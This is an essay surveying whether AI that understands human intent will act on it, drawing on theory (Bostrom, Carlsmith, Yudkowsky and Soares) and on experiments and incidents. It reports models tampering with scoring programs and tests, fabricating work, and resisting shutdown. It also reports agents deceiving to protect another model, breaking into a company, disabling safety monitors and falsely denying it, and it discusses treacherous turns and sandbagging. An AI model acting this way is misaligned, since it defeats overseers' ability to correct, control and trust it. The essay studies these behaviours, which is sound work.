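In November 2025 a similar argument began over one sentence in *Superintelligence*. John David Pressman's essay "Varieties of Doom" listed ideas he thought events had overturned, including the view, which he attributed to Bostrom, that AIs would not understand what people meant by their goals until they were superintelligent. Pressman cited Bostrom's concession about the AI that puts electrodes in people's pleasure centres: "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." Bostrom adds that its final goal is to make people happy, "not to do what the programmers meant when they wrote the code".

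Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that Bostrom's sentence contradicts the view Pressman used it to illustrate. Bostrom grants that the AI understands what people want, and says the problem is its motives. On this reading, Bostrom was making the same point as Bensinger's genie essay, and language models that understand people would not surprise him.

Pressman's reading depends on which stage of the AI's development Bostrom has in mind. Bostrom's sentence describes a finished superintelligence whose goal is wrong because its programmers wrote the wrong one at the start. If they had already had a weaker, correctable system with a good concept of happiness, they could have used that concept instead of writing their own definition. Pressman infers that Bostrom didn't expect them to have one, so understanding would come too late to help. Pressman cites the passage about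 defining happiness in a programming language, and another where Bostrom warns that a small error in a philosophical account of pleasure, or in its translation into code, could be catastrophic. Bostrom also took seriously the idea that AI would improve itself very quickly, leaving little time between a system that understood too little to be useful and one that nobody could correct.

Habryka eventually said that he could see roughly what this argument was, but that the original paragraph hadn't conveyed it. Another commenter objected that Bostrom might have expected weaker systems to understand happiness and still have thought that nobody would be able to extract the concept and install it as a goal. Human brains already contained a good concept of happiness in 2014, but that didn't help programmers.

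Habryka is right about the sentence, which says the AI may understand. Pressman's inference about the rest of the book is plausible, because the programmer's struggle with definitions makes most sense if there is no machine that understands happiness to help. Pressman still expects that naively training a system to satisfy a language model's judgements would definitely give bad results, but he thinks a problem that nobody knew how to approach even in principle has become "merely tricky".

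### Stopping partway through training

Seth Herd addresses that tricky part in *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*. He thinks Mitchell's objection doesn't guarantee safety but does contain a useful suggestion. Early writers worried that a learning machine might improve so suddenly that it escaped before anyone could align it. They concluded that people had to set its goals before it learned anything, so its later knowledge couldn't help them do so. Deep networks have instead improved at a fairly predictable pace, at least below human level. Developers can therefore stop training partway, when a network has human concepts but isn't yet dangerous, and connect its motives to one of those concepts.

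Training on human preferences already does something like this. People judge a limited number of answers, and the network generalises well from them because it already has most of the concepts needed to tell good answers from bad. Herd doesn't find this method promising by itself, but he has more hope for agents built from language models. Their makers can write the top-level goals in ordinary language and rely on the model to interpret them using all its existing knowledge.

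He also describes a plan by the researcher Steve Byrnes to set the goal inside the network. Developers would get the paused system to think about a concept such as human flourishing and record which of its units became active. They would then adjust the part of the system that assigns value so that it valued that pattern above everything else. One difficulty is that developers might not know whether the pattern represents flourishing itself or the kind of text in which people discuss it. A system that valued the text would have little reason to help anyone flourish.

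In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky objected that developers most need an AI to value things like accepting correction and having little impact on the world. He argued that people don't have these values in everyday life, so a network wouldn't find them in its training text. Herd replied that people do write about such ideas, and that accepting correction is mostly an elaboration of continuing to do what certain people say. Herd's argument is stronger, since a network can learn a concept from people who discuss it but don't live by it. It is harder to know whether the network learns the concept precisely enough.

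Herd claims only that his proposal would give a loose initial alignment, which might not last once the system learned more, changed itself or met unfamiliar situations. He also expects the predictable pace of learning to end when a system starts to direct its own learning. The worry that alignment might not last is more pressing under current practice, because developers keep training a model after it has learned to be helpful. They reward it for solving difficult problems, and those rewards could weaken or distort a motive that the developers had carefully connected to the right concept.

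### How a goal can match in training and diverge later

Karnofsky's argument about honesty relied on human judges making mistakes. A trained system can learn the wrong goal even when every judgement is correct, because the training examples may fit more than one goal.

In an essay responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Carlsmith compares an AI motivated by honesty with one motivated by "schmonesty", a concept that leads to the same behaviour in training but differs from honesty in certain other cases. He doesn't define schmonesty, but suppose it means never saying anything that the listener could discover to be false. Suppose also that developers train both AIs on 10,000 questions about dates, sums and computer code, and can check every answer. Both AIs answer every question truthfully and get full marks. Later, each runs laboratory experiments and reports the results.

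| Situation | Can the listener find out? | An AI that values honesty | An AI that values schmonesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | Yes | Tells the truth | Tells the truth |
| Failed experiment, data shared with staff | Yes | Reports the failure | Reports the failure |
| Failed experiment, data only the AI has seen | No | Reports the failure | May report a success |

During training, the second AI is following its own goal, which happens to require the truth, so it isn't pretending. It may understand honesty perfectly, so asking it what honesty means wouldn't distinguish it from the first. Developers could expose the difference by adding questions whose answers look impossible to check but aren't, if they think to do so and the AI doesn't see through the trick.

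A system might also learn to aim at its raters' approval. Soares recalled an old thought experiment of Yudkowsky's in which an AI is unsure whether its objective is what people value or what they approve of. To find out, it constructs an outcome that looks wonderful to people but isn't, and shows it to them. If they approve and it receives its reward, it learns that its objective is approval. Understanding people better makes such an outcome easier to construct.

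It is tempting to think that a network with a rich understanding of human values would at least be more likely to settle on the right goal. A commenter on Barnett's post explained why this doesn't follow, using a simplified model in which training tends to find the simplest goal that fits the examples. "Simple" here means that the goal takes few bits, or yes-or-no choices, to pick out from everything the network already knows. If the intended goal takes *i* bits and a rival that fits equally well takes *c* bits, the odds in favour of the rival are

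2^(*i* − *c*) to 1

Suppose a network with little knowledge would need 500 bits to pick out the intended goal and 490 to pick out the rival. After it has learned about the world, it needs only 30 and 20. Both goals are now far easier to pick out, but the odds are still 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1, in the rival's favour. If learning had instead reduced the figures to 20 for the intended goal and 25 for the rival, the odds would be 32 to 1 in favour of the intended goal.

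Nobody knows the real figures, and actual training doesn't simply choose the shortest description. But the model shows that the modern objection needs more than the early presence of human concepts. Those concepts must also be easier for training to select than rivals such as approval or schmonesty. The good behaviour of language models is some evidence that human concepts often are easier to select, but it would be stronger evidence if the rivals predicted different behaviour in the situations people have examined.

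### How much error is tolerable

Even if training usually produces a goal close to the intended one, people disagree about whether close is good enough. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), a page in the online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it isn't. They imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the desire for novelty. It might find the best possible day and repeat it for ever. They don't expect this failure, because engineers who could get that close could probably include the missing value too. They use the example to show that a system powerful enough to achieve its goals exactly may create a future that lacks whatever its values leave out.

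They don't think that a small amount of concern for people would help much either. Suppose that an AI devotes a billionth of the universe's resources to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, in which case humanity would end the first time someone wished for that. It might decide that all animals count as people to nearly the same degree and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Its other preferences might also lead it to alter the people it kept, much as a nature lover with enough power might remove the parasites that torture animals.

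Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers wouldn't have to load every human value into an AI separately. They think humanity could, in principle, build an AI with the goal of doing what people mean. But they call this a "pipe dream" for AIs that developers grow through training without understanding how they work. They also think it's more important for an AI to let people correct it when they discover a mistake, and they expect its willingness to be corrected to be hard to preserve as it becomes more capable.

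Carlsmith grants that slightly wrong values could be disastrous in a system that used enormous power to shape the long-term future, but he denies that developers have to build such a system. They can aim for AI that follows instructions safely, meaning it doesn't resist shutdown, stop people from changing its values or take over. He thinks this aim tolerates far more error.

His reason is that safe instruction-following mainly requires motives about actions. An AI that cares only about outcomes chooses whichever action it expects to lead to the best future, which may be deception or a seizure of power. Even an AI with perfect long-term values would have reason to take over, since it could then bring about the future it rightly preferred. An AI that cares about following instructions rejects any action that isn't allowed, without trying to maximise the amount of instruction-following in the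 universe.

Carlsmith compares this with recognising cats. An image classifier doesn't identify cats quite as people do, and changes to a picture too small for a person to notice can fool it. It can still sort ordinary photographs well, including ones unlike those it was trained on. Searching for the image that the classifier rates as most cat-like is a much harsher test, because the search will find any place where its concept of a cat is wrong. He thinks rejecting a forbidden action is more like sorting photographs, while optimising the future is more like the search. The comparison also applies to Barnett's proposal. A language model's moral judgement may be good enough to veto bad plans but not good enough to serve as a score that a much more powerful system tries to maximise.

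This makes schmonesty look less alarming. Carlsmith points out that two people can have slightly different ideas of honesty and still agree in nearly every real situation. An AI with a slightly wrong concept would be dangerous only if the concept failed in a situation that arose and mattered. In the laboratory example, the failure requires data that nobody else can see, so the developers could prevent it by recording the data themselves.

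He doesn't think this settles the matter. Companies will want AIs that pursue long-term results, and limits on how they do it will often get in the way. An AI told to make as much money as possible over ten years, without lying, may find some other harmful method that its instructions don't mention. If its aversion to lying is too weak, a large enough gain will outweigh it. If the aversion is absolute, the AI may become too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange motives to make smarter-than-human AIs refuse power, although he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

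The two positions apply best to different levels of capability. Yudkowsky and Soares are most persuasive about a system with so many ways to take over that some gap in its motives is bound to matter. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with earlier systems, which have fewer such options and could help people work out how to make their successors safe. He suggests that if a few copies of an AI went wrong, the others could help deal with them. If a million copies each had a one in 10,000 chance of going badly wrong, and the failures were independent, about 100 would misbehave and about 999,900 would remain to help. But developers can't safely assume that the failures would be independent, because copies of one model have the same weights, and a situation that sets off a flaw in one could set it off in all of them.

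OpenAI is now trying to make human intent the foundation of its models' behaviour. It described this aim in October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which revises its public account of how it wants its models to behave.

OpenAI can tell a model to do what people intend and leave it to interpret the phrase, because its models learn what such phrases mean before OpenAI trains them to obey. The programmer Bostrom imagined didn't have this option. But a model that has to infer what people intend has more room for error than one that only checks whether an action is allowed, and writing down a goal doesn't make it the model's objective.

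## What present AI systems do when they know what was intended

The sceptic's premise is that a system that knows what people want will do it. Researchers can now test this by asking a language model what its user wanted and comparing the answer with what the model did. Many cases of AI misbehaviour don't settle the matter, because the system may have misread the request or been given conflicting instructions, so that it couldn't obey one without breaking another. A case counts directly against the premise only if the system can state what its user intended and acts against it anyway.

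The racing agent that went round in circles collecting points knew too little about the game to realise that it was cheating, as the nonprofit evaluator METR points out in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Sceptics expect errors like that to disappear as systems improve. Cases of conflicting instructions are also weak evidence that systems knowingly depart from what was intended, since a system that breaks one order to obey another is still trying to do something its user asked for.

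Researchers have two ways to tell whether a system misunderstood what the user intended or understood it and acted otherwise. They can ask the system whether its conduct fits the user's intent, and reword the instructions to see whether the conduct stops. A model that answers correctly afterwards may not have used that knowledge when it acted. But the objection that AI would understand what we want works only if that understanding governs what the system does, so unused knowledge is also a problem for the objection.

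### Cheating on programming tasks

METR found its examples while testing how well AI agents could develop software and do AI research without help. It had first tried the tasks on people and other agents to make sure the instructions were clear. In one task, o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. A scoring program would time o3's program and compare its output with a known correct answer. o3 wrote code that found the answer the scoring program had already computed, returned it as its own, and interfered with the timing so that the work seemed to take almost no time.

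METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. In this case, o3 clearly knew it was departing from what the user intended. On some other tasks, though, it didn't recognise what it had done and reliably answered that its conduct was what the user wanted.

Telling o3 not to cheat barely helped. On another task, METR added various instructions to the prompt and ran each version 20 times. o3 still planned to cheat in most runs when told to solve the task as intended or not to cheat, and in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. METR admits that this last version was rather contrived and o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real. It also suggests that models may see such tests as games where finding a loophole is part of the challenge.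 The cheating would then be a kind of misreading, but that is hard to reconcile with ten answers of "no".

The rate of cheating varied widely between sets of tasks. METR detected cheating in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30 percent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR thinks one reason for the difference may be that the RE-Bench tasks let the model see the whole scoring program. People who attempted the same tasks had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. However, people also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

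*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes cheating easier to count by setting tasks that nobody could complete honestly. It takes existing programming problems, each with a written description and a set of automatic tests, and alters the tests to contradict the description. In one problem, the correct result for one input is 2, but the altered test accepts only 3. The instructions tell the model to follow the description when it conflicts with the tests, so any program that passes the tests violates the description.

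Some models edited the tests despite an explicit ban. Others wrote programs that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or that redefined "equal" so that every comparison succeeded. The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal on short problems and much less on large software projects, as these cheating rates show.

| Tasks | Model | Looser instructions | Strictest instructions |
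|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Large projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Large projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |

The loosest version of the instructions told the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which conflicted. The strictest told it to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not shape its code to get past it. The strictest version nearly ended GPT-5's cheating on the short problems, so most of that cheating probably came from the conflict. On the large projects, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 still cheated about half the time, even though the instructions plainly said what to do instead.

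The set-up may have pushed the models towards cheating. A model whose program failed got a list of the failed tests and had to try again, up to ten times. When Zhong and colleagues gave the models a way to hand a faulty task to a person and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate on the large projects fell from 54 percent to 9 percent and o3's from 49 percent to 12 percent. The option reduced Opus 4.1's rate much less. Pressure to continue therefore explains much of the cheating by OpenAI's models, but not all of it.

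### Cheating at other kinds of work

Models cheat outside programming too, even though programming is unusual in that a machine can score it automatically, and it might have been the only place they learned to cheat. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested leading models in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. Every model cheated at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 cheated most often, and two Claude models cheated least.

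In one setting, the model has to complete a batch of tasks, one of which is to summarize an article whose file is empty. The prompt mentions that a script will check only that every task has an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that the file was empty, read the script, and made up a summary. Nobody would want that summary, but the user had asked for every task to be finished, so the model may have been responding to conflicting demands. When the prompt allowed models to skip tasks they couldn't do, the fabrication rate fell to 7 percent for Grok 4 and below 3 percent for all the others.

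In another setting, the model records sales on the last day of the quarter, when the valid sales won't reach its quota. It can make up the difference in several ways suggested in its emails, such as logging a colleague's sale as its own. This was one of the settings where models cheated most, but explicitly forbidding it brought the rate close to zero. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that users can't list every possible trick in advance, so a ban would probably work less well outside the laboratory.

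They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. The trained model cheated more in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. These increases are relative, so a rise of 170 percent would take a cheating rate from 10 to 27 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings but only 43 percent in the others, perhaps because much of the training consisted of coding problems.

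Karnofsky's argument about fallible judges would lead one to expect an increase of this kind. But part of the increase occurred because some of the untrained models were too weak to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

Rewarding this kind of cheating in training may also make a model more likely to sabotage code and oversight or to feign agreement with its trainers' aims. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite, among other evidence for this, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and others. If this is right, a flaw in the scoring of programming exercises could affect how a model behaves in situations unrelated to programming.

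### The shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model learned that its next request for a problem would run a script that shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting shutdown if it went on to answer further problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

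Milton Mueller, a technology policy scholar at Georgia Tech, attributes such results to conflicting instructions. In his view, the models had orders to solve the problems and no reason to think the shutdown was more important. Palisade's variations on the test mostly support this explanation. When instructed to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting altogether and o3 resisted in only 2 percent of runs. Grok 4 still resisted in 72 percent, and in 67 percent when the prompt added that the instruction applied even if the shutdown interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction." Grok 4's resistance is harder to attribute to conflicting instructions, since it resisted in 67 percent of runs even when the prompt included a way to resolve the conflict.

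Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar but stricter experiment, which counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7 percent of episodes when it had no advance warning, and in 84 percent when the prompt said that a shutdown message might come and that it should obey. When the prompt also made clear that shutdown took precedence over the problems and explained how to comply, Gemini complied in all 1,000 episodes. It also complied in all of another 1,000 episodes where the prompt said it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same wording worked on o3 and o4-mini.

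The researchers also read the reasoning that Gemini wrote before it acted. When it failed to comply after a warning, it wrote that it needed to finish its main task or at least save its progress. In 89 percent of those episodes, its reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive, though they allowed that a mild preference for survival might remain.

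A critic replied in the comments that the clearer prompt showed only that these models prioritise explicit instructions over avoiding shutdown. They had still worked out that being switched off would stop them from finishing, which is the reasoning that instrumental convergence describes. A member of the team answered that this was reasoning about one task, not a general tendency towards self-preservation. The critic is closer to Bostrom's meaning, because the pi calculator in Bostrom's argument would also preserve itself only for the sake of its task. But the result gives the sceptic some support too, because nearly all the models did what people wanted once it was clearly stated, even though this meant giving up the task.

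Newer models have shown the behaviour too. Fortune (2026) reports an experiment by researchers at two University of California campuses, who gave seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a task that would lead to the shutdown of another AI model. According to the researchers, the models defied their instructions and used deception to protect the other model. This is harder to explain as an attempt to finish the assigned work, because finishing it would have shut the other model down. The researchers found the behaviour in all seven models, but that doesn't establish how often each would do it.

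### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what Greenblatt and two METR researchers found in about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Over one week, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately helped each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

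The investigators found that the agents' most common stated reason for joining was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Finding the solutions to particular tasks was a less common reason. The agents had already found a general way to produce the answers, but they mistakenly worried that the scoring program would reject an answer if it detected that they had cheated.

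That worry makes misreading an unlikely explanation. An agent that tries to make its cheating look legitimate has information about what the test's designers would accept. The survey agent described earlier used its knowledge of its makers' wishes the same way. In July, however, the main target was a program rather than a person, and the investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

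The task was somewhat ambiguous, because a hacking test involves intrusion of a kind, and at least one agent had concluded that it couldn't solve its own task legitimately. But none of this required an attack on another company. The investigation's terms didn't cover why the agents cared so much about their scores. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced those motives.

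Two incidents that OpenAI described in October are less clear. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent was instructed not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and later treated this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. Another agent was moving a program to a new system and removed its safety monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both much newer than the models in the experiments above.

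Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards and then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. This looks like a misreading, but a suspiciously convenient one, since a person told not to send chat messages would hardly think that covered security alerts. The false denial is more troubling if the agent had an accurate record of what it had done than if it had lost track. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The company is still trying to find out whether the models follow instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring.

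### Products in ordinary use

In December 2025 Mueller, who also argues that no AI could be all-powerful, said no such behaviour had appeared in deployed products. The July and October incidents don't contradict him, because they involved agents that OpenAI was testing or using internally. But his statement was already doubtful when he made it. Two months earlier, Zhong and colleagues had quoted a developer who complained that a coding assistant "just casually deleted my test file" instead of fixing the fault the tests had exposed. The o3 examples METR published in June 2025 also came from the publicly released version, although METR observed them in its own tests.

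The evidence against him has since become much stronger. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions* describes a study, linked to Britain's AI Security Institute, of thousands of real interactions with models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and X. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the researchers documented nearly 700 cases in which agents acted against their users' direct orders, and reports of misbehaviour rose fivefold. Many more people may have been using agents, or reporting on them, by the end of the period, so the rise doesn't mean that agents became five times as disobedient. A direct order is hard to misread, but an agent can lose track of one during a long session, and at least some of the cases may have been lapses of that sort.

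Schneier and Raghavan, in *AIs as Modern Genies*, give further examples from 2026. One agent ran into a problem during a routine job and, while trying to solve it, deleted a company's database and all its backups. Another got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. They propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions drift from what a person meant. They think it is needed because a benchmark can measure whether an agent completes its tasks without measuring how, so an agent that books the gym class by cancelling a stranger's place would get full marks.

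EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) disputes this, saying that people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared and that the real fault is giving agents too much authority with nobody watching. It favours measuring whether an agent asks for approval before it takes a consequential step that nobody authorised. That would be easier to score than what someone "really meant", and it would catch the gym agent, but not an agent that fabricates a summary while staying within its authority.

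Neither measure would be enough to test the objection about understanding. Suppose two agents each depart from their users' intentions in 50 of 1,000 tasks. The first can't say what the user wanted in any of the 50, while the second can in all of them. They have the same rate of drift, but a better understanding of people would fix only the first agent's failures. Schneier and Raghavan seem to mean the first kind of failure, since they write that AI can't yet grasp the unstated context of a request. o3's answers to METR suggest that some present systems are closer to the second agent. Researchers could tell the two kinds of failure apart by asking a fresh copy of the model what the user wanted in each case, and then report them separately.

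### How often models do what people mean

These cases can mislead, because people collect failures and seldom report the times an agent did as it was told. METR detected no cheating in 99.3 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, though it warns that it may have missed some. In Palisade's tests, serious resistance to shutdown came mainly from one of the thirteen models, and Thorstad suggests that most of the results for the other twelve count as evidence against such resistance being widespread. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found at least one model with a low rate of cheating in most of their settings, so the tasks don't seem to make cheating unavoidable.

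The sceptic's best evidence is that clear instructions cut GPT-5's cheating on short problems from 92 percent to 1 percent and ended resistance to shutdown in Google DeepMind's experiment. A system indifferent to what people wanted, like the genie that knows but doesn't care, would have no reason to respond so strongly to a clearer statement of it. It might if it expected punishment, but a model that expected punishment for cheating would presumably have cheated less to begin with. Present models seem to give a lot of weight to what their users say they want. In some situations they also give weight to scoring well or finishing the job, and sometimes they put that ahead of what the user asked for.

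A system can comply in 1,000 episodes and still fail later. If its true rate of resistance were 0.3 percent, it would have about a 5 percent chance of showing no resistance in 1,000 episodes, but it would resist about 3,000 times in a million uses. That rate might be tolerable for most products. For a very powerful system, it would depend on how much damage a single failure could do and whether people could undo it.

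If the objection is right, compliance should also improve as systems become more capable. The evidence for this is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on the large projects. However, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than its older Sonnet 3.7, while OpenAI's models showed less improvement. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how much reasoning a model did before it answered. All the models they tested this way cheated more overall with high reasoning than with low, but the effect was small, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced cheating.

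Comparisons like these are hard to interpret because cheating takes skill. A weak model may fail to cheat for the same reason it fails to solve the problem, so its low rate is weak evidence about its motives. Differences between companies are more informative. Grok 4 and the Claude models were all capable enough to cheat, but Grok 4 did so far more often, which suggests that how developers train a model strongly influences whether it acts on what it knows. That fits Pinker's reliance on sensible designers better than any claim that compliance comes with intelligence.

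### From these systems to a superintelligence

The sceptic's premise is no longer tenable if it means that a system able to state what people want will always do it. The model o3 is a counterexample, and the agents in the July incident probably are too. Pinker blamed the imagined disasters on misunderstanding, but o3 understood the request when it took the answer from the scoring program.

The cases give much less support to the idea that a more capable system would have terrible goals. As far as anyone can tell, the agents were trying to get high scores and finish tasks. They sought unauthorized access and information, as instrumental convergence predicts, but they did so to pass a test. Thorstad notes that Palisade's experiment didn't involve any significant harm, so it doesn't show whether a model would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake. An agent that cheats on a test might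 still refuse to hurt anyone, as many people who cheat would.

Good behaviour in these tests is also an uncertain guide, partly because models sometimes notice that they are being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a few cases where a model's output mentioned this, and they cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it more likely to misbehave in some tests. Attempts to remove cheating could make the problem worse. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor misses. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, AI monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on large projects. A falling rate of detected cheating could therefore mean that a model has become more honest or better at avoiding detection.

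Some results would count against the argument for existential risk. If models knowingly departed from what people intended less often as tasks grew longer and harder, including in situations they couldn't distinguish from real use, it would be more reasonable to expect a very capable system to do what people meant. Critics can fairly complain if people who worry about the risk treat bad behaviour as confirmation and good behaviour as concealment, since no evidence could then count against the argument. The evidence from 2025 suggests that knowing departures become more common on larger tasks, at least for one model. When one test in each task was altered and the instructions were strict, GPT-5 cheated on 2.9 percent of the short problems and 76 percent of the large projects, though it also had more tools to cheat with on the large projects.

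## The picture of AI as a god and the criticism of it

The agents in these experiments and incidents could fool a scoring program or break into a company's computers, but taking over the world would require far more power. People who raise the second objection think that writers on existential risk have simply imagined that power by describing a future machine as if it were a god.

In the picture of AI as a god, the machine knows everything relevant, can do anything it chooses, and acts as a single agent without rivals, and people can't understand it. These four attributes come from different writers, and a machine could have any one of them without the others.

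### Who supplied each attribute

Pinker, a critic, called the AI in the disaster stories omniscient. The writers he criticises usually claim less, though some of their claims are extravagant. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps not the leading one, by the third frame. That is much less than knowing everything, but the machine would still be inferring an enormous amount from very little evidence.

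The idea of unlimited power draws heavily on the Golem Genie. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) ask the reader to imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years and demand a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If the reader tells it to maximise pleasure, it will fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one intensely pleasant experience. The golem of Jewish folklore is similarly obedient, and in one story it polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper.

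The genie's "literalness" about rules relates to the first objection, and its "superpower" to reshape reality relates to the second. Muehlhauser and Helm call the story an intuition pump, an imagined case that brings out the reader's judgement. They use it to suggest that no moral theory yet devised would be safe to enforce everywhere without exception. The genie has to be unstoppable for that purpose, just as the trolley problem needs a trolley that can't be stopped.

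But Muehlhauser and Helm then call the thought experiment analogous to the future that Good predicted, and write that a real machine "could trivially develop" self-replicating nanotechnology. The thought experiment doesn't support this claim about the world, and critics are right to object to the word "trivially". Bostrom was more careful in a 2003 essay, where he wrote that it was hard to think of a problem that a superintelligence couldn't solve or at least help people solve. This is still a very strong claim, but a machine can help solve a problem without being all-powerful.

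Muehlhauser and Helm explain in a footnote that they write about a single AI for simplicity. They accept that several AIs might compete for years or decades, and think the results could be even less predictable. Bostrom relies more heavily on a single agent. He argues in *Superintelligence* that the first superintelligence could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it from shaping the future. Carlsmith's version of the risk argument doesn't require a single dominant AI, because he counts the combined effect of many systems.

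The fourth attribute appears in the investor Ian Hogarth's Financial Times essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), which warned of "a force beyond our control or understanding". Hogarth chose the label "God-like" because he thought the abbreviation AGI, for artificial general intelligence, failed to convey how enormous the change would be. He defines it as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it. This definition is much weaker than the label, since people have transformed the world without being gods. Hogarth later describes a dispute over whether AGI will be "God-like or merely 'human level'", which leaves out everything in between, including the systems Carlsmith is worried about.

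The company leaders Hogarth quotes make very large claims about AI without mentioning gods. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind looked forward to "radical abundance". His colleague Shane Legg said in 2011 that a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of humanity would do so "pretty efficiently". Sam Altman of OpenAI described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". The Go champion Ke Jie did compare DeepMind's program to "a god of Go", but only in reference to the board game.

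Critics sometimes introduce the comparison to a god themselves. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan writes that Altman presents OpenAI as bearing the burden of "creating God-like intelligence". In the sentence O'Sullivan quotes, Altman says only that the company wants AGI to benefit all of humanity. Timnit Gebru, who researches the present harms of AI, told developers, "Don't attempt to build a God." She recommended well-defined systems with limited purposes, and Hogarth points out that many researchers who fear a catastrophe recommend the same thing.

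Being beyond understanding is the least useful of the four attributes to the risk argument. If nobody could tell what a superintelligence would do, nobody could predict that it would seek power. The argument requires a machine whose general direction is predictable even though its individual moves are hard to foresee, like a chess program that will beat its opponent in a way the opponent can't anticipate.

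### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

The best philosophical version of the comparison with God concerns how people reason about such a machine, whatever its powers. Danaher's 2015 paper *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* argues that Bostrom defends his position with the same move that some philosophers use to defend belief in God. Danaher was a sympathetic critic who wanted to "debug" the risk argument.

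The philosophers are responding to the problem of evil. A God who was all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. William Rowe imagined a deer dying slowly in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Its suffering seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none, which is evidence against such a God.

Sceptical theists reject the step from "this suffering seems pointless" to "this suffering is probably pointless". They say that humans know of only some of the goods and evils that exist, and have no reason to think these are a representative sample. God might have a reason for the deer's suffering that no human could grasp. On this view, suffering that looks pointless isn't evidence that God doesn't exist.

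Bostrom's critics suggest keeping a new AI in a "box", a closed environment that simulates real situations, and releasing it only after it has behaved well in many trials. Bostrom answers that a sufficiently intelligent unfriendly AI may realise that behaving well is the way to get out. It would reveal its real goals only once it was so strong that "human opposition is ineffectual". He calls this the treacherous turn. Danaher observes that this argument, like sceptical theism, blocks the inference from how things seem to how they are. Sceptical theists deny that apparent evil is evidence of real evil, just as Bostrom denies that an AI's apparent goodness is evidence of real goodness. Both appeal to a superior mind with plans that people can't see.

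Danaher admits that some amount of testing might satisfy Bostrom, but he doubts it. Bostrom raises the treacherous turn against several proposals for controlling AI and warns readers not to interpret it too narrowly. An AI might deliberately fail hard tests to hide its abilities. It might even accept its own destruction if it predicted that the engineers would build a successor with a similar goal.

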